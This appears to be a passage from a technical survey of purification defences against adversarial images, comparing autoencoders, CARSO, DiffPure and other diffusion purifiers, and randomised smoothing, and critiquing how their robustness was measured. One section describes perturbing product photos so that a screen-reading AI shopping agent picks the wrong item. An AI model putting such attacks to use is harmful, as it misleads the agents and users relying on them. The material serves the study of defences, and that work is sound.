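If the system runs 500 sequences of 30 passes, one prediction takes 15,000 passes. Computing a gradient requires roughly three times as much computation, equivalent to 45,000 passes, so 100 attack steps take the equivalent of 4.5 million. If a graphics card can run 100,000 passes a second through a small autoencoder for digits, the attack takes about 45 seconds per image.

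An attacker could start with far fewer than 500 sequences per step. With 20, the gradient is five times as noisy, but 100 steps take under two seconds. If one sequence per step were enough, as it was against random padding, 200 steps would take little more computation than a single prediction by the defence. The attacker should draw new sequences at every step so that the attack isn't fitted to one fixed sample, as it was with the 21 padding patterns. Since this classifier receives an average image, the attack should also average the end images before computing the loss. Testing the finished attacks on all 500 sequences would show which ones had worked.

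Ordinary EOT may still fail here, and more draws would hardly help. An example is the map f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³, which has attractors at −1 and 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to the starting point. From 0.2, about 84% of the sequences reach 1 and the rest reach −1, so the average end value is about 0.68. From 0.1, only 69% reach 1 and the average falls to 0.38. The average changes smoothly with the starting point, but after 30 passes nearly every individual sequence has a slope close to zero, because the change comes from the few sequences that switch basins. A sample of gradients will usually miss those few, so the attack will appear to have no gradient to use.

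The attacker can instead compare average outputs at two nearby images, as SPSA does. The defender averages to get the same answer each time, but this also makes the attacker's comparison possible. The end value of a single sequence from 0.2 has a standard deviation of about 0.73, which would hide the difference between 0.68 and 0.38. Averaging 500 sequences reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03, which makes the difference easy to see.

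For real images, such comparisons take more computation than gradients because they have to cover many directions. With 50 random directions per step and 100 steps, the attack would need 150 million passes, or about 25 minutes per image at the assumed speed. Searching for a basin border by repeated halving is faster. The labels are steady except very close to the decision boundary, and 20 halvings along one line would take 300,000 passes, or about three seconds.

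## Autoencoders combined with adversarial training

Most of the purifiers described so far learn from clean images, random noise or attacks on the classifier alone, so their training does not prepare them for an attacker who targets the whole system. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacks on itself, could do so. Some researchers train the autoencoder on attacks against the whole system and leave the classifier unchanged. Others add a reconstruction step to a classifier that has already had adversarial training. Both approaches should be compared with an adversarially trained classifier that has no reconstruction step. On CIFAR-10, the figure to beat is the 75.28% robust accuracy in Bunzel's survey, whose newest models date from 2024.

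### Training only the autoencoder

Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, put an autoencoder f in front of an ordinary classifier C and solve

minimise over φ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(C(f(x + δ)), y) + λ D(f(x), x) ]

where φ stands for the autoencoder's parameters and D measures how far a clean image is from its reconstruction. In each training step, PGD attacks a batch of images through f and C together, and the autoencoder then learns from the attacked images while the classifier's parameters stay frozen. The hope is to pay for adversarial training only once. Li, Tian and colleagues estimate that it typically multiplies training time by 10 to 30, and a classifier that changes has to go through it again.

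The table shows accuracy under PGD for attackers with different knowledge. The substitute attacker queries the system and trains a copy of it on the outputs.

| System and attacker | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, no attack | 99.1% | 63.5% |
| Autoencoder, unaware | 97.1% | 62.8% |
| Autoencoder, substitute | 97.6% | 60.9% |
| Autoencoder, full knowledge | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| Adversarially trained classifier, no attack | 99.5% | 71.1% |
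| Adversarially trained classifier, full knowledge | 97.2% | 48.2% |

Attacks with full knowledge of the defence reduce accuracy the most, as expected. The results also show that this defence doesn't have the weakness of Boytsov and colleagues' front ends, which failed against images built for the classifier alone. The robustness therefore looks real, but it is lower than what the same classifier gets from adversarial training, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also 7.6 points lower. PGD used the same settings in testing as in training, with only ten steps on CIFAR-10, so a longer attack might lower both full-knowledge figures.

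Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack left 82.7% accuracy on MNIST with the autoencoder and 93.0% with the adversarially trained classifier. Li, Tian and colleagues report no limit on the attack's distortion, so these high figures probably mean that it stopped too early, as with Defense-GAN.

### One autoencoder for several classifiers

In *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019) trained a single autoencoder to protect three ordinary classifiers, periodically switching to another of the three at random during training. For CIFAR-10 they used a U-Net, which has direct connections from encoder to decoder like those in Liao and colleagues' denoiser. They tested it with 20-step PGD at 8/255 through the autoencoder and classifier together, starting from ten random points per image.

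| CIFAR-10 classifier | Adversarially trained: clean | Adversarially trained: PGD | Ordinary, with autoencoder: clean | Ordinary, with autoencoder: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.49% | 45.89% | 80.06% | 45.34% |
| VGG-19 | 71.95% | 39.73% | 78.22% | 42.94% |
| Small network with five layers | 69.48% | 36.40% | 79.60% | 45.16% |

The autoencoder barely changes the strongest classifier's robust accuracy but adds almost nine points to the weakest's, so all three end up at roughly the same level. This is probably because the autoencoder adds many trainable layers, which provide most of the robustness whichever classifier follows them. A larger classifier might have gained as much from ordinary adversarial training.

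The autoencoder does not have to reconstruct its input. Li, Tian and colleagues set λ to 0 on MNIST, so the training objective did not require the output to resemble the input. When Vaishnavi and colleagues trained with the classification loss alone, the outputs were unrecognisable to a person but carried information that the network's classifiers could use. The next table compares training losses on Fashion-MNIST, under 100-step PGD with a budget of 0.2. The unseen classifier was not used to train the autoencoder, and the last row shows both classifiers after their own adversarial training.

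| Training | Known classifier: clean | Known classifier: PGD | Unseen classifier: clean | Unseen classifier: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, classification loss | 87.59% | 68.29% | 33.60% | 22.54% |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction loss | 89.26% | 21.87% | 88.38% | 28.71% |
| Autoencoder, both losses | 87.40% | 63.98% | 74.44% | 49.67% |
| No autoencoder | 87.73% | 62.16% | 79.11% | 61.28% |

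The robustness comes mainly from the classification loss. Training the autoencoder to restore attacked images gives much less robustness, but keeps its output usable by other classifiers. Combining the two losses gives the unseen classifier some protection, though less than adversarial training would.

Autoencoders protected unseen classifiers better on MNIST, where the combined loss left 85.33% accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-10, Vaishnavi and colleagues could not transfer the robustness at all. Li, Tian and colleagues also tested unseen classifiers, but only on MNIST. An autoencoder trained with one convolutional classifier left between 88.2% and 90.9% accuracy under full-knowledge PGD with three others, and 71.8% with a network with a quite different design. Training with three classifiers raised the last figure to 85.4%. The evidence for a robust front end that fits any classifier therefore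 comes from handwritten digits and, to a lesser extent, small pictures of clothing.

### Fine-tuning a purifier that already works

A later version of this design starts from a purifier already trained to restore images. In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) add Gaussian noise to the input, make four copies with a different quarter covered in each, and use the purifier to fill in the covered areas. The final image contains only the filled-in pixels, so no input pixel reaches the classifier directly. They then fine-tune the purifier on FGSM images with both a reconstruction loss and a classification loss, keeping the classifier fixed.

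Fine-tuning raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.57% to 72.85% with a GAN-based purifier, and from 44.73% to 59.18% with an autoencoder-based one. On CIFAR-100, the gain with the autoencoder was under two percentage points. The attack was AutoAttack at 8/255 with averaging over random draws (EOT).

These comparisons isolate the effect of adversarial training on the purifier better than the 2019 ones. However, the tests used only 512 images, so the margin of error is about four percentage points. AutoAttack with EOT can also greatly overestimate the robustness of random defences, as it did with Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned defence. The 72.85% figure is therefore not good evidence that the purifier beats the best adversarially trained classifiers.

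### DISCO

In *DISCO*, Ho and Vasconcelos (2022) train a purifier on adversarial images made in advance. They argue that a defence does not need a model of whole images, because a small perturbation leaves the overall structure intact and only local detail needs repair. An encoder computes 64 numbers for each pixel, and a small second network predicts the pixel's clean colour from the numbers for the surrounding 3-by-3 block. The purifier has 1.6 million parameters, far fewer than most image classifiers, and learns from 50,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. The attacked images come from running PGD against a classifier alone, so training never includes an attack on the purifier.

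On CIFAR-10, DISCO had 89.26% clean accuracy and 85.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 66.58% under AutoAttack for the best adversarially trained model in the comparison. The two robust figures are not directly comparable, because AutoAttack had full access to the adversarially trained model but, for DISCO, had access only to the classifier and not to the purifier in front of it.

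Images built that way are easy to disrupt. *IRAD* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines DISCO's kind of local representation with learned pixel shifts, but it also tests a simple shift that involves no learning. Shifting each attacked image by 1.5 pixels in both directions and interpolating between neighbouring pixels raised accuracy from 0% to 42.30%. Copying the nearest pixel instead of interpolating gave only 0.93%, so the slight blur from interpolation probably accounts for most of the gain.

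When the attacker knew about DISCO and used BPDA, accuracy fell to 47.18%. Applying the purifier five times in a row raised it to 57.77%. Earlier purifiers scored less than 1% in the same comparison, so this is a large improvement. However, both of DISCO's networks are differentiable, so the attack could have used exact gradients instead of BPDA's approximation. As with Yuan and He's feedback loop, the approximation may get worse with each extra stage, which would explain why accuracy rose. There appears to be no published re-test of DISCO with exact gradients, so both figures are upper limits on its robust accuracy.

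Ho and Vasconcelos also suggest choosing the number of stages at random. An attack prepared for two stages left accuracy at 52.0% when the defence used two stages, 55.3% when it used one and 59.8% when it used three. An attacker could prepare for all three possibilities at once, but Ho and Vasconcelos did not test this. They count the extra time needed to attack several stages as an advantage, but generating one adversarial image took less than three seconds even with ten stages.

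They also placed DISCO in front of three adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. The most robust classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 34.96% to 50.6%, and its clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. But the attack again targeted only the classifier, so these figures don't show whether DISCO improves on adversarial training when the attack targets DISCO as well.

### An autoencoder inside the training loop

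Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, train an autoencoder on clean images, freeze it, and then train the classifier on attacks that pass through both. For CIFAR-10, the autoencoder has three layers with three small filters each, or about 250 parameters, and no bottleneck. They regard it as a projection onto the manifold of natural images, but a network this small can hardly represent that manifold.

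The results for one classifier, a ResNet-18, are remarkable at first sight. All attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Adversarial training | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.75% | 82.34% |
| FGSM | 58.72% | 79.21% |
| PGD | 53.51% | 82.19% |
| AutoAttack | 48.45% | 82.20% |
| PGD, transferred from a ResNet-34 | 61.27% | 61.13% |
| AutoAttack, transferred from a ResNet-34 | 61.94% | 63.96% |

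AutoAttack appears to barely reduce the protected classifier's accuracy, and a single FGSM step reduces it more than PGD does. This is because, as Li, Yin and colleagues acknowledge, the defence works only while attackers don't know about the autoencoder. The FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack figures in the upper rows therefore apply to an attacker who targets the classifier without the autoencoder, although the classifier was trained to work behind it.

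The transferred attacks are a better measure of the autoencoder's contribution because they come from a different network, so they do not depend on whether the attacker knows about the autoencoder. They reduce the protected classifier's accuracy to 61.13%, 21 points below its accuracy under the supposedly stronger direct attack, and leave the two classifiers within about two points of each other. On this evidence, nearly all of the 33.75-point gain under AutoAttack comes from running the attack against the wrong system.

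To keep the autoencoder secret, Li, Yin and colleagues propose choosing it at random from a large group and keeping replacements ready. MagNet similarly chooses its autoencoder at random, and Carlini and Wagner defeated it by training copies. The network here is small, so copies would take little compute to train. An attacker with full knowledge can run PGD through the autoencoder and classifier together, as in training.

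### CARSO

The most ambitious combination is CARSO, described in *Blending adversarial training and representation-conditional purification via aggregation improves adversarial robustness* (2023). It classifies an image as follows:

1. The image goes through an adversarially trained classifier, and CARSO records the values inside many of its layers.
2. A small network compresses these values into a summary of 512 numbers on CIFAR-10.
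3. CARSO draws eight random codes. From each code and the summary, a decoder produces a possible clean version of the image.
4. The same classifier computes logits for all eight versions.
5. CARSO combines the logits into one prediction.

CARSO's decoder receives the classifier's response to the image, never the image itself. The decoder comes from a variational autoencoder trained on a mixture of clean images and FGSM and PGD attacks on the classifier, always with the clean image as the target. After training, CARSO discards the part of the encoder that processes the image.

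The main test used the version of AutoAttack for random defences, at 8/255. It runs two forms of PGD, one on cross-entropy and one on a ratio of logit differences, each with 100 steps and 20 random draws per step. The gradients are exact and go through the whole system. This version leaves out Square Attack, so every part of the test relies on gradients.

| Images | Classifier alone: clean | Classifier alone: robust | CARSO: clean | CARSO: robust |
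|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% | 86.86% | 76.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.85% | 39.18% | 68.06% | 66.65% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 65.19% | 31.30% | 56.32% | 53.56% |

A separate 200-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, also with 20 draws per step, left accuracy at 76.89%. The best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison, a network about four times as large, reaches 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that network first in the RobustBench ranking, though Bunzel's top figure is slightly higher. On CIFAR-100, the best adversarially trained classifier reaches about 43%, so CARSO would be about 24 points ahead.

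If these figures were right, reconstruction would add between 8 and 27 points to a classifier that is already robust. The way CARSO combines its outputs gives reason to doubt them. If lᵢₐ is the logit of class i for reconstruction a, the probability of class i is

Pᵢ = (1/Z) · Πₐ exp(exp(lᵢₐ)) = (1/Z) · exp(Σₐ exp(lᵢₐ))

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. CARSO therefore picks the class with the largest sum of exponentials. The CARSO paper argues that this makes it hard for an attacker to win by changing only a few reconstructions. Lowering a logit indeed has a limited effect, because its exponential cannot fall below zero. Raising one can have a huge effect. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 in seven reconstructions, a wrong class has 7 in the eighth, and all other logits are 0. The correct class scores about 1,040 and the wrong one about 1,104, so one reconstruction outvotes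 seven. Plain averaging would pick the correct class easily. Dividing by Z cannot help, since it affects all classes equally.

Yet the tests show the opposite. With the same decoder and classifier, CIFAR-10 results under three rules were:

| Rule for combining outputs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of logits | 86.88% | 0.86% |
| Average of probabilities | 86.88% | 0.92% |
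| CARSO's rule | 86.86% | 76.13% |

The paper takes this as proof of the rule's importance, but a more likely explanation is that the rule masks gradients. If the correct class has a logit of 3 and another class 1 in all eight reconstructions, their sums differ by 139, and the probability of the wrong class is about 10⁻⁶⁰. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient disappears. AutoAttack's built-in checks raised no warning for CARSO, so the gradients were probably not zero throughout, but they may still have been too unreliable for the attack to follow. The same checks raised warnings for a majority vote, which scored 86.02%, and the paper dismisses that result as gradient masking.

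Other results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-100, the attack lowers CARSO's accuracy by only 1.4 points, while the classifier inside it loses almost 35. In another test, with a classifier that had no adversarial training in both of the classifier's roles, CARSO still had 70.70% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 2.4 points below its clean accuracy. The paper checked that accuracy falls below random guessing at a budget of 0.95, but that budget lets an attacker replace almost the entire image, so the attack may succeed even with poor gradients.

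Researchers could build adversarial images against the version that averages logits, then submit them to CARSO with its own rule. This simple test would do much to settle the matter. The eight reconstructions come from the same summary, so if most of them show the wrong class, both rules will probably make the same mistake. The published results include no such test, so the most informative comparison for now is between the averaging version and the classifier alone. Adding the decoder reduced robust accuracy from 67.73% to 0.86%, which suggests that the reconstruction step gave the attacker another way to cause errors and that the reported gain comes from the rule for combining outputs.

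## Purification by many noisy denoising steps

Energy-based and diffusion purifiers clean an image in many small steps, often hundreds, adding fresh random noise along the way. They are the large-scale methods most similar to repeated, randomised passes through an autoencoder. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tests with more accurate gradients found diffusion purifiers less robust than adversarially trained classifiers, reversing earlier results. Adding Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and taking a vote over the classifier's predictions gives a provable guarantee, but only against small perturbations.

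### Moving an image towards lower energy

An energy-based model is a network U that assigns each image a single number, its energy. Low energy means high probability:

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Stochastic Security* puts such a model in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and changes the image by Langevin sampling:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) ∇U(xₖ) + τzₖ

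Here τ is the step size and zₖ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every entry. Because −∇U equals ∇ log p, a step without the noise has the same form as Alain and Bengio's formula for one pass of a denoising autoencoder. The noise keeps the image moving among probable images instead of settling at an attractor.

In the long run, the result of Langevin sampling no longer depends on the starting image, including any perturbation. But sampling seldom moves an image from one low-energy region to another, so the image should keep its class for a long time. Fine detail fades first, as in repeated passes through a denoising autoencoder. If a feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, each step multiplies its average deviation from the mean by 1 − τ²/(2s²). The table shows how much of a deviation is left for τ = 0.01, an illustrative value.

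| Steps | Fine detail, s = 0.1 | Coarse feature, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 99.5% |
| 1,500 | 0.05% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0.7% |

Somewhere between 100 and 100,000 steps, the fine detail is gone but the coarse content remains. However, a perturbation along a coarse direction survives just as well as that content.

The experiments showed a similar pattern. Up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness, and the gains levelled off at about 2,000. *Stochastic Security* used 1,500. Most energy-based models cannot run for that long, because their images become oversaturated and the classifier no longer recognises them. To prevent this, training switches partway through from Adam to plain stochastic gradient descent.

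The defence averages the classifier's logits over about 150 parallel runs. Its accuracy was 84.12% on clean images and 54.90% under a BPDA attack at 8/255 that averaged over random draws (EOT). Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training reached 45.8% in the same comparison. The attack treated all 1,500 denoising steps as the identity when computing gradients, so 54.90% is only an upper limit on the defence's robust accuracy.

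### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise at every level, from slight to complete. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned one into a purifier called DiffPure. It first mixes the attacked image xₐ with Gaussian noise ε:

x(t*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · ε

The noise level t* lies between 0 and 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises. DiffPure then returns from t* to 0 in small steps:

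x ← x + (b/2)x + b · s(x, t) + √b · z

where b is a small number set by the noise schedule, z is fresh noise, and s(x, t) is the network's estimate of ∇ log pₜ(x). The density pₜ describes natural images with noise of level t added. Langevin sampling follows the density of clean images throughout, whereas each diffusion step uses the density for the current noise level.

In Nie and colleagues' tests, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. A Langevin version of the same model kept 38.54%, and a version without noise in the denoising steps kept 39.86%. DiffPure may have scored higher partly because its random steps made it harder to attack.

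### Choosing the noise level

Adding more noise masks the perturbation better but also destroys more of the image. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this is equivalent to adding noise to each entry with a standard deviation of about 0.17 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 43 brightness steps.

They prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images come closer together as the noise increases, but the theorem does not establish how close they are at t* = 0.1. An attack that changes every entry by eight intensity levels has a length of 1.74. That is ten times the standard deviation of the noise along the attack's direction, so the noise is far too weak to hide the perturbation. The denoising steps have to remove it, and an attacker can target those steps.

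A second theorem limits the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · Cₛ

where γ grows with t*, C depends mainly on the number of pixels, and Cₛ on the size of the network's estimates. The right-hand side is never smaller than the length of the perturbation, so the theorem cannot show that purification has removed anything. At t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the middle term alone is nearly eight times the length of a full 8/255 attack.

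The best noise level therefore has to come from experiments. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) varied it from 30 to 300 steps out of 1,000. Clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell.

### The same defence under better gradients

Ordinary backpropagation through all of DiffPure's steps needs more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. This method needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

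Lee and Kim removed the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps and differentiated through those directly. The resulting gradient differs slightly from that of the full defence, but it was far more useful to the attack. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) then computed exact gradients in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. MEFA stores only the image and the noise at each step. During backpropagation it recomputes one step at a time, which roughly doubles the computing time but keeps graphics memory use constant.

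The table shows what happened to DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, always with the same type of classifier, a WideResNet-28-10.

| Test | Gradient | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Identity (BPDA) | PGD | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Fewer, longer steps | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | Fewer, longer steps | PGD | 46.84% |
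| Du and colleagues | Exact | PGD | 41.76% |

The choice of attack mattered as much as the gradient. With Lee and Kim's gradients, PGD with 20 random draws per step lowered accuracy by almost 17 points more than AutoAttack, which often does badly against random defences. Each test used only about 510 images, so the last drop of five points is hardly larger than the sampling error. *ADBM* (2024) reports a similar decline for a larger classifier, from 71.29% in the original test to 51.13% in Lee and Kim's test and 45.83% under its own attack.

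The scoring method can also distort the results. *DiffAttack* (2023) describes an attack designed to handle vanishing gradients, limited memory and randomness, and reports 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure under that attack. Du and colleagues ran the attack and measured 61.57% accuracy when they scored each image by the average of 50 purified copies, so that chance misclassifications would not count as successful attacks. They used the same scoring for their own 41.76% result.

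The energy-based defence lost far more accuracy, falling to 6.08% under exact gradients. Du and colleagues had to retrain the energy model with a smoother activation function for this test, so the figure does not apply directly to the original network. But the retrained model's accuracy under BPDA was 49.80%, close to the original's 54.90%, which suggests that the earlier robustness was mostly due to BPDA's approximate gradient.

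DiffPure was much more accurate under attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5. Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% accuracy and Du and colleagues 77.65%. However, an attack of 8/255 can be more than three times as large in L2 norm. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier was 40.93% in the original test, 38.71% in Lee and Kim's and 22% under MEFA, although the last figure comes from only 100 images.

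Lee and Kim also attacked two defences outside this family using their exact gradients. The accuracy of DISCO, the purifier that repairs local detail, fell to 0%, from 47.18% under BPDA. The classifier that moves features to stable points kept 49.28% accuracy, but the same classifier without that step kept 53.69%. This strengthens the evidence that stable points need not add robustness.

### Repeating the purification

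A defender can repeat the cycle of adding and removing noise several times. In Lee and Kim's tests, more rounds raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. But the best attack on three rounds used gradients through only two of them, and the best attack on five rounds used gradients through three. Longer chains evidently gave worse gradients, so part of the apparent gain in robustness may be gradient masking.

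Their own defence uses eight rounds of adding noise and denoising, with less noise in the early rounds than in the later ones, and averages the results of ten runs. Its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, was 55.82%, nine percentage points higher than DiffPure's in the same test. An adversarially trained classifier of the same size had an accuracy of 66.01% under PGD. Putting a diffusion purifier in front of a stronger adversarially trained classifier reduced its accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%, and adding more noise reduced it further to 52.97%.

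Another purifier, GDMP, pulls the image back towards the input during denoising to preserve its content. The table shows two versions, one based on squared pixel differences and the other on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity.

| Pull towards the input | Clean accuracy | BPDA | Better gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared pixel difference | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
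| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The input contains the perturbation, so a stronger pull toward the input restores the attack along with the content. Accuracy under BPDA was nearly the same in all three cases, so BPDA did not reveal this effect.

The clearest test of repeated deterministic passes uses JPEG compression. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compressed and decompressed ImageNet photographs 50 times before classifying them. They then attacked this defence with perturbations of up to 8/255, computing gradients through different numbers of passes.

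| Passes in the defence | Passes in the attack's gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 67.92% |
| 50 | 10 | 58.76% |
| 50 | 5 | 43.56% |
| 50 | 1 | 7.10% |
| 1 | 1 | 5.50% |

Clean accuracy with 50 passes was 69.92%, so the attack through all 50 seemed to have almost no effect. The attack through one pass showed that the other 49 added less than two points. Unlike an attractor classifier, JPEG stores no training images, so the two may behave differently.

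### Compression with realistic detail

Räber and colleagues also tested neural compression models, which are autoencoders trained to store an image in few bits. Some fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, instead of returning a blurred image. One model, CRDR, has a setting that controls how realistic its output is. On ImageNet at 4/255, 400 attack steps with exact gradients left 19.22% accuracy at high realism and 7.68% at low realism. With ten steps, accuracy was 36.10% and 16.24%, respectively.

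Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes the defence harder to attack without masking gradients. The high-realism figure fell by less than a point between 200 and 400 steps, so this attack had nearly converged. But clean accuracy was also higher at high realism, 62.02% against 46.14%, which accounts for some of the difference in robustness. They also find some gradient masking when CRDR runs repeatedly.

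Hyperprior, a different compression model, shows how misleading exact gradients can be. It still had 78.92% accuracy after 400 attack steps at 4/255, and replacing its gradient with random numbers gave 79.22%, so the gradient carried no useful information. When Räber and colleagues trained a separate network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients instead, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

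CRDR lowered both clean and robust accuracy for all 11 of the adversarially robust ImageNet classifiers tested. The best of these had 70.66% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 without CRDR and 66.76% with it.

### Amplified noise

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, add far more noise than DiffPure, enough to hide most of the image. To recover the content, each early return step mixes the denoiser's result with a target close to the input:

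new x = (1 − w) · (denoised x) + w · (input + u)

The weight w shrinks as the noise falls. The vector u has a random direction and a length between two limits, so the targets form a ring around the input. Nguyen and colleagues intend this ring to be close enough to the input to preserve the content and far enough away to avoid the perturbation. But the best outer limit in their tests was about 0.5 to 0.6, while an attack at 8/255 can be at least 1.74 long. A random step of 0.5 to 0.6 leaves nearly all of such an attack in place.

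The later steps, which use no target, appear to remove most of the perturbation. When Nguyen and colleagues continued the correction through the last step, robust accuracy was close to zero because the model rebuilt the perturbation. Their theorem shows that the corrected image stays near the input with high probability, but that input may be the attacked image, and the theorem does not cover the image's class.

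On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, NADD kept 59.52% accuracy under PGD with 20 draws per step, compared with 55.82% for Lee and Kim's defence. NADD is also faster, taking 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image compared with 46.98. It uses fewer than 40 steps, which is few enough to compute exact gradients.

Nguyen and colleagues also report a record of 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack, but the 42.15% they give for Lee and Kim's defence was measured under PGD with averaging. On CIFAR-10, NADD kept 71.09% under AutoAttack, almost 12 points more than under PGD, so the ImageNet comparison does not establish a record. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed specifically for NADD to future work.

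### Purifiers for agents that read screens

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers for an AI agent that looks at a web-shop page and picks one of five products. The attacker changes the photo of a wrong product so that the agent chooses it. The changes are visible at the perturbation budget of 64/255, but people could still recognise the products.

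Lin, Guo and colleagues' main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise to the parts of the page that the agent's model attends to most. They ran it with four denoising steps instead of the official 200. The table gives accuracy on 60 attacked pages. It lists the attack as unaware because the attacker, which they call grey-box, does not know about the purifier.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost, points | Unaware attack | Adaptive attack |
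|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Same, with more background noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| One noise level everywhere | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |

Diffusion clearly did better than JPEG and lost a similar amount of clean accuracy. The adaptive figures for diffusion are upper limits, because the attack averaged only two random draws per step. With 60 pages, most of these figures also have a margin of error of more than ten points.

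Adjusting the noise to the input added little. Removing the attention mask changed accuracy under the unaware attack by 3.3 points, within the margin of error. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) proposes estimating a separate noise level for each image. On the web-shop pages, this method had 56.7% accuracy under the unaware attack, while a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy had 75.0%. The visible perturbations hardly raised the estimated noise level. Under the adaptive attack, the method's accuracy fell from 45% to 30% on a subset of 20 pages.

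Purifiers for agents also have to preserve small text. Shrinking the input to the diffusion model's usual 256 by 256 pixels lowered scores on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points. Running the same purifier on overlapping tiles of the full-size image lowered them by only 4.0 points.

### A guarantee from noise and a vote

Randomised smoothing gives a proved lower limit on robust accuracy. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. If the top class has probability p above one half, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an L2 length below

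R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: it gives the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the values lie.

The proof considers the worst possible classifier. Among all classifiers that give the top class with probability p at x, the one most vulnerable to a perturbation δ has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Moving the image by δ lowers the probability of the top class to

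Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Any other classifier does at least as well, so the result holds however much the attacker knows.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58. In practice, p has to be estimated from a sample. If the classifier assigns the same class to all 100 noisy copies in a sample, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the proved radius is 0.38. With 100,000 copies, all assigned the same class, the radius is 0.95. A larger σ increases R for a given p, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p.

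An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, first passes each noisy copy through a denoiser. The theorem still applies because it holds for any classifier, including the denoiser and original classifier combined. A bad denoiser lowers p, and with it the radius, but does not invalidate the proof.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and an existing classifier, with no further training. On ImageNet, they proved 71% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, which was 30 points more than denoised smoothing had achieved and 14 more than the best earlier result by any method. This budget is small for large photographs. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each colour value by a third of one brightness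 step, so the result is not comparable with those at 4/255.

In this method, the diffusion model's noise estimate is slightly off, so the classifier receives images that differ from its training data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) corrects this mismatch and reports higher certified accuracy and a larger average certified radius than earlier diffusion versions.

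The formula may also explain why DiffPure resisted attacks within the L2 budget of 0.5 but not at 8/255. Its first stage in effect adds Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.17. With a vote over many runs and p = 0.99, the proved radius would be 0.39. A radius of 1.74 would require Φ⁻¹(p) to be about 10, which no realistic number of samples could establish.

### Why repeated augmented passes have no such guarantee

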